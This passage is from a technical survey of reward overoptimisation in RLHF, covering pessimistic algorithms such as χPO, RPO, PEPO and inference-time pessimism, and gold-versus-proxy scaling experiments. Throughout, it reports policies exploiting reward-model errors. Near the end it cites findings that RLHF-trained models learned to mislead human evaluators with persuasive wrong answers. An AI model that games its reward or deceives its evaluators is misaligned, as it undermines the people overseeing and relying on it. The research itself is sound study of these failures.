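Whether the regularised gap is the right score depends on why the developer uses a penalty. Some developers may value closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, for example because it writes fluently and the reward doesn't measure fluency. For them, the penalty is part of what they want. But Zhao, Ye and colleagues describe its role in RLHF as avoiding overfitting to a learned reward. If that is its purpose, the penalty is a safeguard, and incurring it isn't a real loss. For example, overestimating the rare answer B produced a regularised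 gap of 0.21, but A and B were equally good, so no user would have received a worse answer.

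## Provable methods that need no explicit confidence set

Pessimistic MLE values each policy under the least favourable reward in a confidence set. With linear rewards, a single matrix formula gives this value. With a neural network, the learner would have to search for the weights that make the policy look worst while still explaining the labels almost as well as the best fit. This search is a training run, and the learner would have to repeat it whenever the policy changed. An ellipsoid around the estimated weights is no easier to use, because its matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Using only the 4,096 features of the last layer cuts this to 17 million, but the penalty then ignores errors in the features.

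Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that measuring uncertainty efficiently may be the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models. Several methods avoid this problem by changing the penalty, the training loss or the way the model samples its answers.

### How reward errors grow as the policy moves

Suppose the labelled answers come from the reference policy. Let Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error in the estimated reward, and let ε be its root-mean-square size over the reference policy's answers. For one prompt and a new policy π,

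average of |Δ| under π
= average under π_ref of (π(a)/π_ref(a)) · |Δ(a)|
≤ ε · sqrt( average under π_ref of (π(a)/π_ref(a))² )
= ε · sqrt( 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref) )

The first step reweights the answers, and the second uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last line defines the chi-squared divergence, χ², as the average of (π(a)/π_ref(a) − 1)² under the reference policy, which is zero when the two policies agree. For comparisons, ε is the error in reward differences between pairs of the reference policy's answers. The same bound then applies to a policy's estimated advantage over the reference policy.

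The quantity 1 + χ², written here as C̄, also measures coverage, because it equals the average of π(a)/π_ref(a) under π. C̄ can't exceed the largest ratio, C*, and can be far smaller. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, one rare answer raised C* to 10,000, but C̄ is only about 101.

The KL divergence can miss a dangerous change of policy. Suppose the new policy moves a probability of 0.1 to an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times, and takes it proportionally from the other answers. Then

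KL = 0.1·log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats
χ² = 0.1²/0.000001 + 0.9²/0.999999 − 1 ≈ 10,000

(A nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural.) The inequality therefore allows the reward error to grow by a factor of 100. The error grows this much if the learner overestimates the rare answer's reward by 1 and is right about everything else. Its root-mean-square error is then 0.001 on the data, and its average error under the new policy is 0.1.

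If all answers are in fact equally good, this move still appears to gain 0.1, which is more than its KL penalty of 0.053 with η = 20. The best KL-regularised policy goes much further and gives the rare answer 99.8% of the time. A smaller η would prevent this but would also limit changes that the data support well.

### A penalty that gives a lower bound

The inequality provides a lower bound on the value of every policy. Measure values relative to the reference policy, as comparisons require. Then V(π) is at least V̂(π) − ε·sqrt(C̄(π)). For any positive β,

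ε · sqrt(C̄(π)) ≤ (β/2) · C̄(π) + ε²/(2β)

because the difference between the two sides is a square. The last term is the same for all policies, so the learner can ignore it and choose the policy with the highest V̂(π) − (β/2)·C̄(π). This requires no search over reward functions. Comparing the chosen policy with any other policy π* gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ ε·sqrt(C̄(π*)) + (β/2)·C̄(π*) + ε²/(2β)

The only coverage that appears in the bound is the comparator's. The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. With ε = 0.02 and C̄(π*) = 4, the best β is 0.01 and the bound is 0.08. Making β ten times larger or smaller raises the bound to about 0.24.

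The best β depends on C̄(π*), which the learner usually doesn't know. Setting β = ε instead gives a bound of 0.09 in this example. But if C̄(π*) were 100, the bound would be 1.21, compared with 0.40 for the best β.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model by writing the reward in terms of the policy, as β·log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + β·log Z(x), where β = 1/η is the weight of the KL penalty. If a labeller preferred a₊ to a₋, the terms with Z(x) cancel and the loss for that comparison is

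−log σ( β·log(π(a₊ | x)/π_ref(a₊ | x)) − β·log(π(a₋ | x)/π_ref(a₋ | x)) )

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reports that it matched or outperformed existing methods, including those based on PPO, with almost no tuning. The paper leaves open how overoptimisation would appear in DPO and whether a slight late decline in one of its experiments was an example.

DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities the policy gives to labelled answers. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. The loss reaches its minimum when the second answer has probability zero, regardless of how the other two share the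 probability, so a policy that gives the worst answer half the time can fit the data perfectly.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares DPO with the two-step route when rewards are linear and policies are log-linear, meaning that π(a | x) is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of the features. It derives minimax bounds for both methods, assuming that each solves its optimisation problem exactly. The comparison accounts for the number of labels, the penalty strength, and the dimensions of the reward and policy classes.

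The dimensions matter because they determine how many weights each method estimates. If the reward and the policy use the same features, the reward model and DPO fit the same logistic regression and should reach the same policy. But if the reward depends on 50 known features and the policy has 4,096 weights, the reward model estimates only 50 weights while DPO estimates all 4,096. Squared error in such regressions usually scales like d/n for d weights and n labels, so DPO would need about 80 times as many labels to be equally accurate. The reward model's advantage depends on the 50 features being the right ones, because leaving out something people care about causes an error that more labels won't remove.

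Neither route makes any allowance for uncertainty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore place both among the methods whose guarantees require all-policy coverage.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues' own method, χPO, changes one function in DPO's loss. Where DPO has the logarithm of the ratio z = π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x), χPO has

φ(z) = z + log z

They also clip the implied reward difference to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward.

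The new function comes from a penalty of β·(χ²/2 + KL). DPO relies on recovering each answer's reward from the policy, which is impossible if the answer's probability is zero. A chi-squared penalty alone can produce such zeros, but adding KL keeps all the probabilities positive. The KL term's weight can be any positive fraction of β without changing the guarantee, so the pessimism comes from the chi-squared term.

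For large ratios, φ(z) is close to z, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of growing exponentially. In the one-in-a-million example, with β = 0.05, χPO would make the overestimated answer about 18 times as likely as before, so it would still be very rare.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO's policy is the best one under the mixed penalty for the reward that the policy itself implies. The lower-bound argument then applies, although the learner never fits a reward separately. With a suitable β, their bound is of order

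V·exp(2R) · sqrt( C̄(π*)·log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the reward differences that they can imply. The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, and that the candidates include the best policy under the mixed penalty. The exponential dependence on the reward range remains. The researchers also show that some β achieves this bound for all comparators at once, but say it is unclear how to find it from data.

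They illustrate the difference from DPO with one prompt and four answers. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The learner knows that a₀ is worth 0.5, that either a₁ or a₂ is worth 1, and that the remaining answers are worth 0. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data, in which case the learner can only guess between them. The table shows what happens if a₁ is the good answer but the learner guesses a₂. The loss is relative to always giving a₀.

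| β | DPO gives a₂ | DPO's loss | χPO gives a₂ | χPO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.2% | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.15 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward. With a small β, the error in that reward affects DPO's policy but hardly affects χPO's. With β = 0.15, χPO does worse than DPO because it stays too close to the reference policy. DPO's loss at its best β is about 0.03, and on this prompt it would still shrink like 1/√n.

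Huang, Zhan and colleagues extend the example to every choice of β by adding an equally common prompt on which a₀ is only slightly better than the rest. A β large enough to prevent the mistake on the original prompt is too large to pick out a₀ on the new one. With some constant probability, DPO loses at least a constant times 1/log n for any β, while χPO's bound on the loss is of order 1/√n. With a million labels, 1/log n is about 0.07 and 1/√n is 0.001.

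They trained Pythia-1b, a model with 1 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
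| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates a poor choice of β or too much training far better. But the same β gives χPO a stronger pull towards the reference policy, since it adds a second penalty to DPO's. With each method at its best setting, the difference is 0.7 points, within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points over three training runs. χPO also got worse after four epochs with β = 0.05.

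All this assumes that a single reward explains the labels. If preferences can form cycles, a natural target is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to learn this policy. They construct two problems in which the target policy's ratio is at most 2. Any method, even with unlimited labels, fails on at least one of them by outputting a policy that some opponent beats at least 53% of the time on average. To recognise the target policy, the learner must also know how it performs against opponents that are rare in the data. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee for such preferences, under a stronger coverage condition.

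### A supervised loss as an adversary

Zhan and colleagues suggested replacing the likelihood constraint in their method with a penalty. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an objective of this kind. For each policy π, an imagined adversary chooses the reward function r that minimises

α·[average of r under π − average of r under a baseline policy − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + (average negative log-likelihood of r)

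and the learner picks the policy with the highest resulting value. The adversary wants the policy to look bad, but it pays for any reward function that fits the labels poorly.

A single pair of answers shows how this replaces a confidence set. Suppose π always gives the first answer, the baseline always gives the second, and N of the n comparisons are between these two. If the first answer won a share p of them, setting the derivative to zero shows that the adversary lowers its predicted win rate to

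p − αn/N

With n = 10,000, α = 0.002 and p = 0.73, the predicted win rate is 0.71 if the pair has 1,000 comparisons and 0.53 if it has 100. With 27 or fewer comparisons, the adversary can choose the worst reward difference the class allows.

This form still requires a search for the worst reward function. The practical version reverses the order, so that the adversary chooses a reward first and the policy responds. The best response to r is the KL-regularised policy π_r, and its regularised value is β·log Z(x). Subtracting the reward of a baseline answer a₀, and using the same formula for the reward as DPO, gives

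β·log Z(x) − r(x, a₀) = −β·log π_r(a₀ | x) + constant

The right side is a supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate the baseline's answers. The whole objective becomes

αβ·(average of −log π(a₀ | x) over baseline answers) + DPO loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues call this Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They use the preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline, so their implementation adds a supervised loss on those answers to the DPO loss. In the example with three answers, the extra term moves all the probability to the preferred answer.

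For α and β proportional to 1/√n, the original, adversarial version has a loss of order

[ (1 + exp(R))²·(C_r² + 1)·√(log(M/δ)) + KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ] / √n

where M measures the size of the reward class and C_r is Zhan and colleagues' measure of coverage. The proof assumes that the class contains the true reward, that the learner knows the distribution of prompts, and that the data cover both π* and the baseline. With R = 1, C_r² = 4, a logarithm of 10 and a KL of 3, the full bound, including its constants, falls to 0.1 at about 1.9 million comparisons. With R = 3, it takes about 1.9 billion.

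The practical version inherits this guarantee if reversing the order makes no difference. A convex reward class ensures this, because it contains the average of any two of its members. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form such a class. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that the order can then matter, using the same problem on which DPO fails. An adversary that moves first must pick one of two rewards, and the best response then exploits it. If the class also contained their average, the adversary could value a₁ and a₂ at 0.5 each, and neither would look better than a₀. The supervised loss doesn't help when the baseline is the reference policy, since that policy gives a₁ and a₂ equally often.

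Liu, Lu and colleagues tested RPO on two series of chat models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one series and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, with a standard error of about 4 points. RPO also scored higher than DPO on two public chat benchmarks. Its MT-Bench scores were 7.38 against 7.28 and 7.92 against 7.69, and its length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 23.3% against 21.2% and 15.5% against 15.4%. Most of these differences are small. RPO also kept the probability of preferred answers higher during training. This is weaker evidence that RPO reduces overoptimisation, because its added loss directly rewards a high probability for those answers.

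### When the source of the answers is unknown

χPO's guarantee requires the labelled answers to come from the reference policy, but they often come from other models. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind one of the RPO experiments, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't look up. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method, PEPO, that doesn't need these probabilities.

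PEPO splits the comparisons into L equal parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. A correction to the loss shrinks the reward differences that the policies imply, most when few comparisons support them. In the version that Barla and colleagues analyse, the correction changes a win rate of k/N to k/(N + 2), so an answer that won its only comparison gets a win rate of 1/3. To combine the policies, PEPO puts their implied rewards on a common scale, takes each answer's lowest probability under any policy, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

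Suppose three policies give answers A, B and C the following probabilities, already on a common scale.

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 71% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 24% |

Two of the policies give A their highest probability, but PEPO rarely produces it because the third gives it a low one. Computing the rescaling over all possible answers is infeasible, but PEPO can sample without it. It draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives that answer, divided by the probability from the policy it was drawn from. In this example, PEPO accepts 42% of the answers it draws. It has to draw more when the policies' probabilities differ more.

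Barla and colleagues measure the loss in regularised value and prove that, with S prompts and A answers per prompt, it is at most of order

sqrt( C̄(π*)·exp(R)·S·A² / n )

apart from logarithms and powers of R. They also prove a fast rate of order 1/(βn), with the largest ratio C* in place of C̄. The learner needs to know neither the source of the answers nor C̄. But the proof treats each prompt and answer separately, with no generalization between them, so it says little about a language model.

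For the same setting, Barla and colleagues compare how many labels the three guarantees require. They give a factor of C̄⁴ for RPO. This falls to C̄² when the baseline and the data both come from the reference policy, because C_r² is then at most C̄. Squaring χPO's bound gives exp(4R), not the exp(2R) they print. With these corrections, and with β chosen without knowing C̄, the requirements grow as follows.

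| Method | Labels grow like | A = 10 | A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEPO | exp(R)·C̄·S·A² | 1,400 | 14 million |
| χPO | exp(4R)·C̄²·S·A | 14,000 | 1.4 million |
| RPO, convex rewards | exp(4R)·C̄²·S·A | 14,000 | 1.4 million |

The figures use R = 1, C̄ = 5 and S = 1, and only the ratios between figures are informative. PEPO's requirement is the smallest with fewer than about 100 answers and the largest with more.

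The experiments depart from the theorem in two ways. The theorem requires L = 3.5·log(SA²/δ) policies, which is 43 for 100 prompts, 10 answers and δ = 0.05. In the experiments, two or three policies worked best, and larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each policy had less data. In their main experiments, the researchers applied the rule to one token at a time instead of to whole answers. Sampling whole answers gave a better win rate but took longer.

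The token-level version beat the original model in 76.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised loss. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The standard errors were 1.2 to 1.6 points. These gains are larger than those in the RPO experiments, and were obtained on data whose source violates χPO's assumptions. The win rates don't separate the effect of pessimism from the effect of combining several models. PEPO has to run all its policies to produce an answer and doesn't output a single model for further training. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any method of this kind can combine their guarantee with the general policy classes that χPO allows.

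### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. It can return an answer a only if a is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N·π_ref(a). The ratio of its probability under best-of-N to its probability under the reference policy is therefore at most N. So C̄ is also at most N, and the key inequality limits the average reward error to ε·√N.

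Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer, with a true reward of 1, in 10% of draws and a bad answer, with a true reward of 0, once in 10,000 draws. All its other answers have a true reward of 0.5. The reward model is right about every answer except the bad one, which it values at 1.2, so its root-mean-square error is only 0.012.

| N | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
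| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 1.20 | 0.00 |

Up to about 50 draws, the search mostly finds good answers. After that, it increasingly finds the reward model's mistake.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on every method that uses an imperfect reward model and samples from the reference policy. For any C̄ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, every such method loses at least ε·√C̄/4 on some problem, however many answers it draws. Best-of-N can match this limit if the comparator's ratio never exceeds a known C*. It then needs about C* draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find an answer as good as the comparator's, and its error is of order ε·√C*.

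Best-of-N does less well if only the average ratio, C̄, is small. The comparator can then give some answers with ratios far above C̄, and N must be large to find them. At most a share C̄/N of the comparator's answers have ratios above N, so a rough bound on the loss is C̄/N + ε·√N. With the best N, this bound is of order (C̄ε²)^(1/3). For C̄ = 16 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.12, compared with 0.04 for ε·√C̄. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N does fall short of the limit under average coverage, and that it gets worse once N passes a threshold.

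### Pessimism when choosing the answer

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty while generating answers. Maximising V̂(π) − (β/2)·C̄(π) for one prompt gives

π(a) = π_ref(a) · max(0, r̂(a) − λ) / β

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer with an estimated reward below λ gets no probability, and above λ the ratio to the reference policy grows in proportion to the estimate. The algorithm samples from the regularised policy by accepting or rejecting drafts from the reference policy, so no training is necessary.

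In the example above, with β = 0.01, λ is 0.90. The ratio is about 10 for the good answer and 30 for the bad one, so the policy gives the bad answer 0.3% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.997. More drafts bring the sampler closer to this policy, whereas they move best-of-N towards the bad answer. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, if β is chosen correctly, the method reaches the best possible loss with close to the smallest possible number of drafts. Beyond a point that depends on β, further drafts do no harm.

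The experiments compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on several tasks. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with the general-purpose reward model OASST and several reference policies, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while its estimated reward kept rising. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy didn't fall, and its estimated reward levelled off.

The user still has to choose β, although a wide range of values works well in the example. The average true reward is 0.98 with β = 0.001. It falls to 0.80 with β = 0.0001, which is too little caution, and to 0.77 with β = 0.1, which is too much. The guarantee also depends on ε, which measures the reward model's error on the reference policy's own answers to the given prompt. A reward model trained on another model's answers can have a small error on those answers and a much larger ε.

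## Experiments that measure overoptimisation

The bounds limit how much reward a learner can lose. Measuring the actual loss requires the true reward, which nobody can observe, and asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

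### A reward model as the truth

In this design, a "gold" reward model labels pairs of answers, and researchers train smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimise a policy against a proxy and score its answers with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger because the proxy shouldn't be able to copy it exactly, just as human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture.

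Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold model. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they held out 10% of these for testing. They optimised policies by best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N drafts, and by reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

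The labels contained no noise, since the answer with the higher gold score always won. This departs from the Bradley–Terry model and also removes information, because an answer that is better by 0.01 gets the same label as one that is better by 3. The researchers later rescaled the proxies using labels that included the gold model's confidence.

### The curves from 2022

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

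best-of-N: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and its data. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 standard deviations, at a KL of 6.25 nats. Best-of-N reaches this KL with about 1,400 drafts but would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update can move the policy further.

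The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 drafts, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts, or about 10 nats. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

With 90,000 labelled comparisons for training and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, although the constants changed less regularly with data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same data instead of one made no difference.

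Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both policies' scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as that of stopping training early. This suggests that the penalty is not a complete remedy for overoptimisation, although Gao and colleagues note that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

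They also show that simple noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, with a variance of 1 for the gold scores and 0.25 for the noise. Answers that score 2 above average on the proxy then have an expected gold score 1.6 above average. The proxy overestimates these answers, but selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score. A decline requires a different kind of error, and the researchers mainly attribute it to proxies that fail on answers unlike their training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length after it stops helping.

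### Direct preference methods

DPO has no separate reward model, but its policies can get worse in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO and SLiC replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using seven penalty strengths for each combination of method and size. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

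For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, whereas the largest model's fell little or not at all when trained with IPO. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so overoptimisation doesn't require repeated training on the same comparisons.

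The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The formula Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL), fitted about as well as the one for reinforcement learning. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't show which of these two formulas is right.

People labelled the training data, so some of the decline could reflect disagreement between them and GPT-4. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses a gold reward model as the judge instead of GPT-4, again on summaries and with three random seeds. Its variant of DPO avoided the decline under weak regularisation. Among the settings it compared for that variant, the one with the highest win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL, so a higher KL doesn't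 always mean a worse policy.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the comparisons covering only a tiny share of the possible answers. As in the earlier example with three answers, a policy can minimise DPO's loss while giving much of the probability to an unlabelled answer. If two labels for the same pair contradict each other, it can give that answer all of the probability. In a small artificial problem with one labelled pair, all three methods moved probability to unlabelled sequences. This shows that the mechanism can occur, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the decline in the summaries it caused.

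### More labels and newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with recent models and looked more closely at the number of labels. Their gold model was a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 answers each.

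For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. They fitted this peak as a constant plus a multiple of some function of M, the number of comparisons. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for three of their best-of-N settings.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
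| 0.6 billion | noise-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

More labels raised the peak, with diminishing returns. Reweighting the sampled answers in proportion to exp(η r̂), which approximates the best KL-regularised policy, gave similar fits. The noisy labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula, and about a third of them differed from the noise-free ones. With noisy labels, the √(log M) fits had an R² between 0.947 and 0.963, below the 97% to 99% reported in the paper's abstract.

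The evidence for √(log M) in particular is weaker. Each fit uses ten trained models, and over this range √(log M) and log M are almost linear functions of each other. With noise-free labels, the difference in fit was statistically significant for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

Aouad and colleagues also offer a theory for the law. In their model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. For a policy whose KL is at most K, they prove

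average gain ≤ σ · sqrt( 2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

The term with K limits how far the policy can move. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The learner has no information about other answers, and the best of m independent normal rewards is about σ·√(2·log m) above average. With p = 1, the second term limits the gain to 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise the limit by only 37%.

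This derivation matches the experiment less closely than the fit suggests. If rewards are independent, labels for some answers contain no information about any others. But the evaluation used new prompts with unlabelled answers, where the theorem would predict no gain. The proxies gained because they could generalize, and the model represents generalization only through p.

Overoptimisation doesn't occur in the theory either. The theory's proxy is the expected gold reward given the labels, so the average proxy and gold scores are equal for any policy. Extra KL then doesn't improve the gold score, but it doesn't reduce it. The theorem gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't explain the decline below that bound.

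The experiment also does not test the 1/√n rate from the earlier proofs. If the loss relative to a fixed good policy shrinks like 1/√M, the gain should approach a ceiling as M grows. Aouad and colleagues compared four functions, none of which levels off in this way. They also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the larger datasets had more kinds of prompt as well as more labels.

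### Labels for the policy's own answers

If poor coverage causes the decline, labels for the new policy's answers should help more than the same number of labels for the old policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides some evidence on this. Its experiment isn't offline, because it collects new labels in four rounds, but it helps to separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of which answers are labelled.

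In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters and used PPO to optimise a policy with 410 million parameters against it. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model no longer collapsed at high KL, even when the proxy was trained on only the latest round's labels. That proxy had no more labels than the first-round proxy, so the improvement apparently came from labelling different answers. The latest-round setting was run with only four seeds.

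Combining the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. Gao and colleagues had predicted from their formula that k rounds would add β·d·log k to the gold score, which also implies diminishing returns. Wolf and colleagues didn't fit that formula to their results.

They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on held-out instructions, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. The distributions moved apart again at high KL in every round, and fastest in the first. This supports the prediction that reward errors grow as a policy moves further from its data.

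### Human judges

Researchers had seen overoptimisation with human judges before the gold-and-proxy experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI optimised policies to different degrees against one reward model, and labellers compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

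The study also found a reward model bias towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, human judges preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model used for training policies preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Optimisation can exploit this bias, and a gold model that shared it would score the longer summaries as improvements.

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), policies overoptimised when the labels came from people or from simulated annotators with added variability, but not when GPT-4 supplied the labels without that variability. The paper suggests that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse. Noise can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation with noise-free labels. But experiments without noise may understate the problem for human data.

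Human judges can also miss a decline. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares human approval with correctness on tasks with known answers. Training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. In a further test on 160 questions, training directly on correctness made the answers more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

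Treating a gold model's score as the truth avoids some of these difficulties. It makes the loss measurable, but only the part that comes from differences between the labels and the proxy. Gao and colleagues name the other source of error, the difference between the labels and what people actually want, as the main limitation of their experiment. The bias that all labellers share, described earlier, is an error of this second kind. The gold model and proxies in the experiment also had the same architecture, and any errors they shared would not appear in the gap between their scores.

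### How the curves compare with the theory

The theory explains why the true reward can rise and then fall. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives the whole curve for a problem with finitely many actions, using the formula for the best KL-regularised policy. The calculation is easy for the earlier best-of-N example, in which a good answer worth 1 has probability 10%, a worthless answer that the reward model scores at 1.2 has probability 1 in 10,000, and all other answers are worth 0.5.

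| η | KL in nats | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 6.9 | 1.15 | 0.25 |

As with best-of-N, the policy moves first towards the good answer and then towards the overestimated one. The shape of the decline depends on how common and how large such overestimates are. None of the earlier bounds predicts the constants α and β, so the fitted formulas remain empirical.

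Larger proxies did better with the same 90,000 labels, although the bounds for linear rewards get worse as the number of features grows. The bounds assume that the true reward lies in the class of functions the learner considers, but a small proxy may be unable to represent the gold reward. A larger proxy also starts with better features from its original training. These advantages of size can outweigh the added error from estimating more weights.

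The experiments are consistent with the theory that accuracy on the labelled data is not enough to ensure a good policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and policy quality within any one model size.

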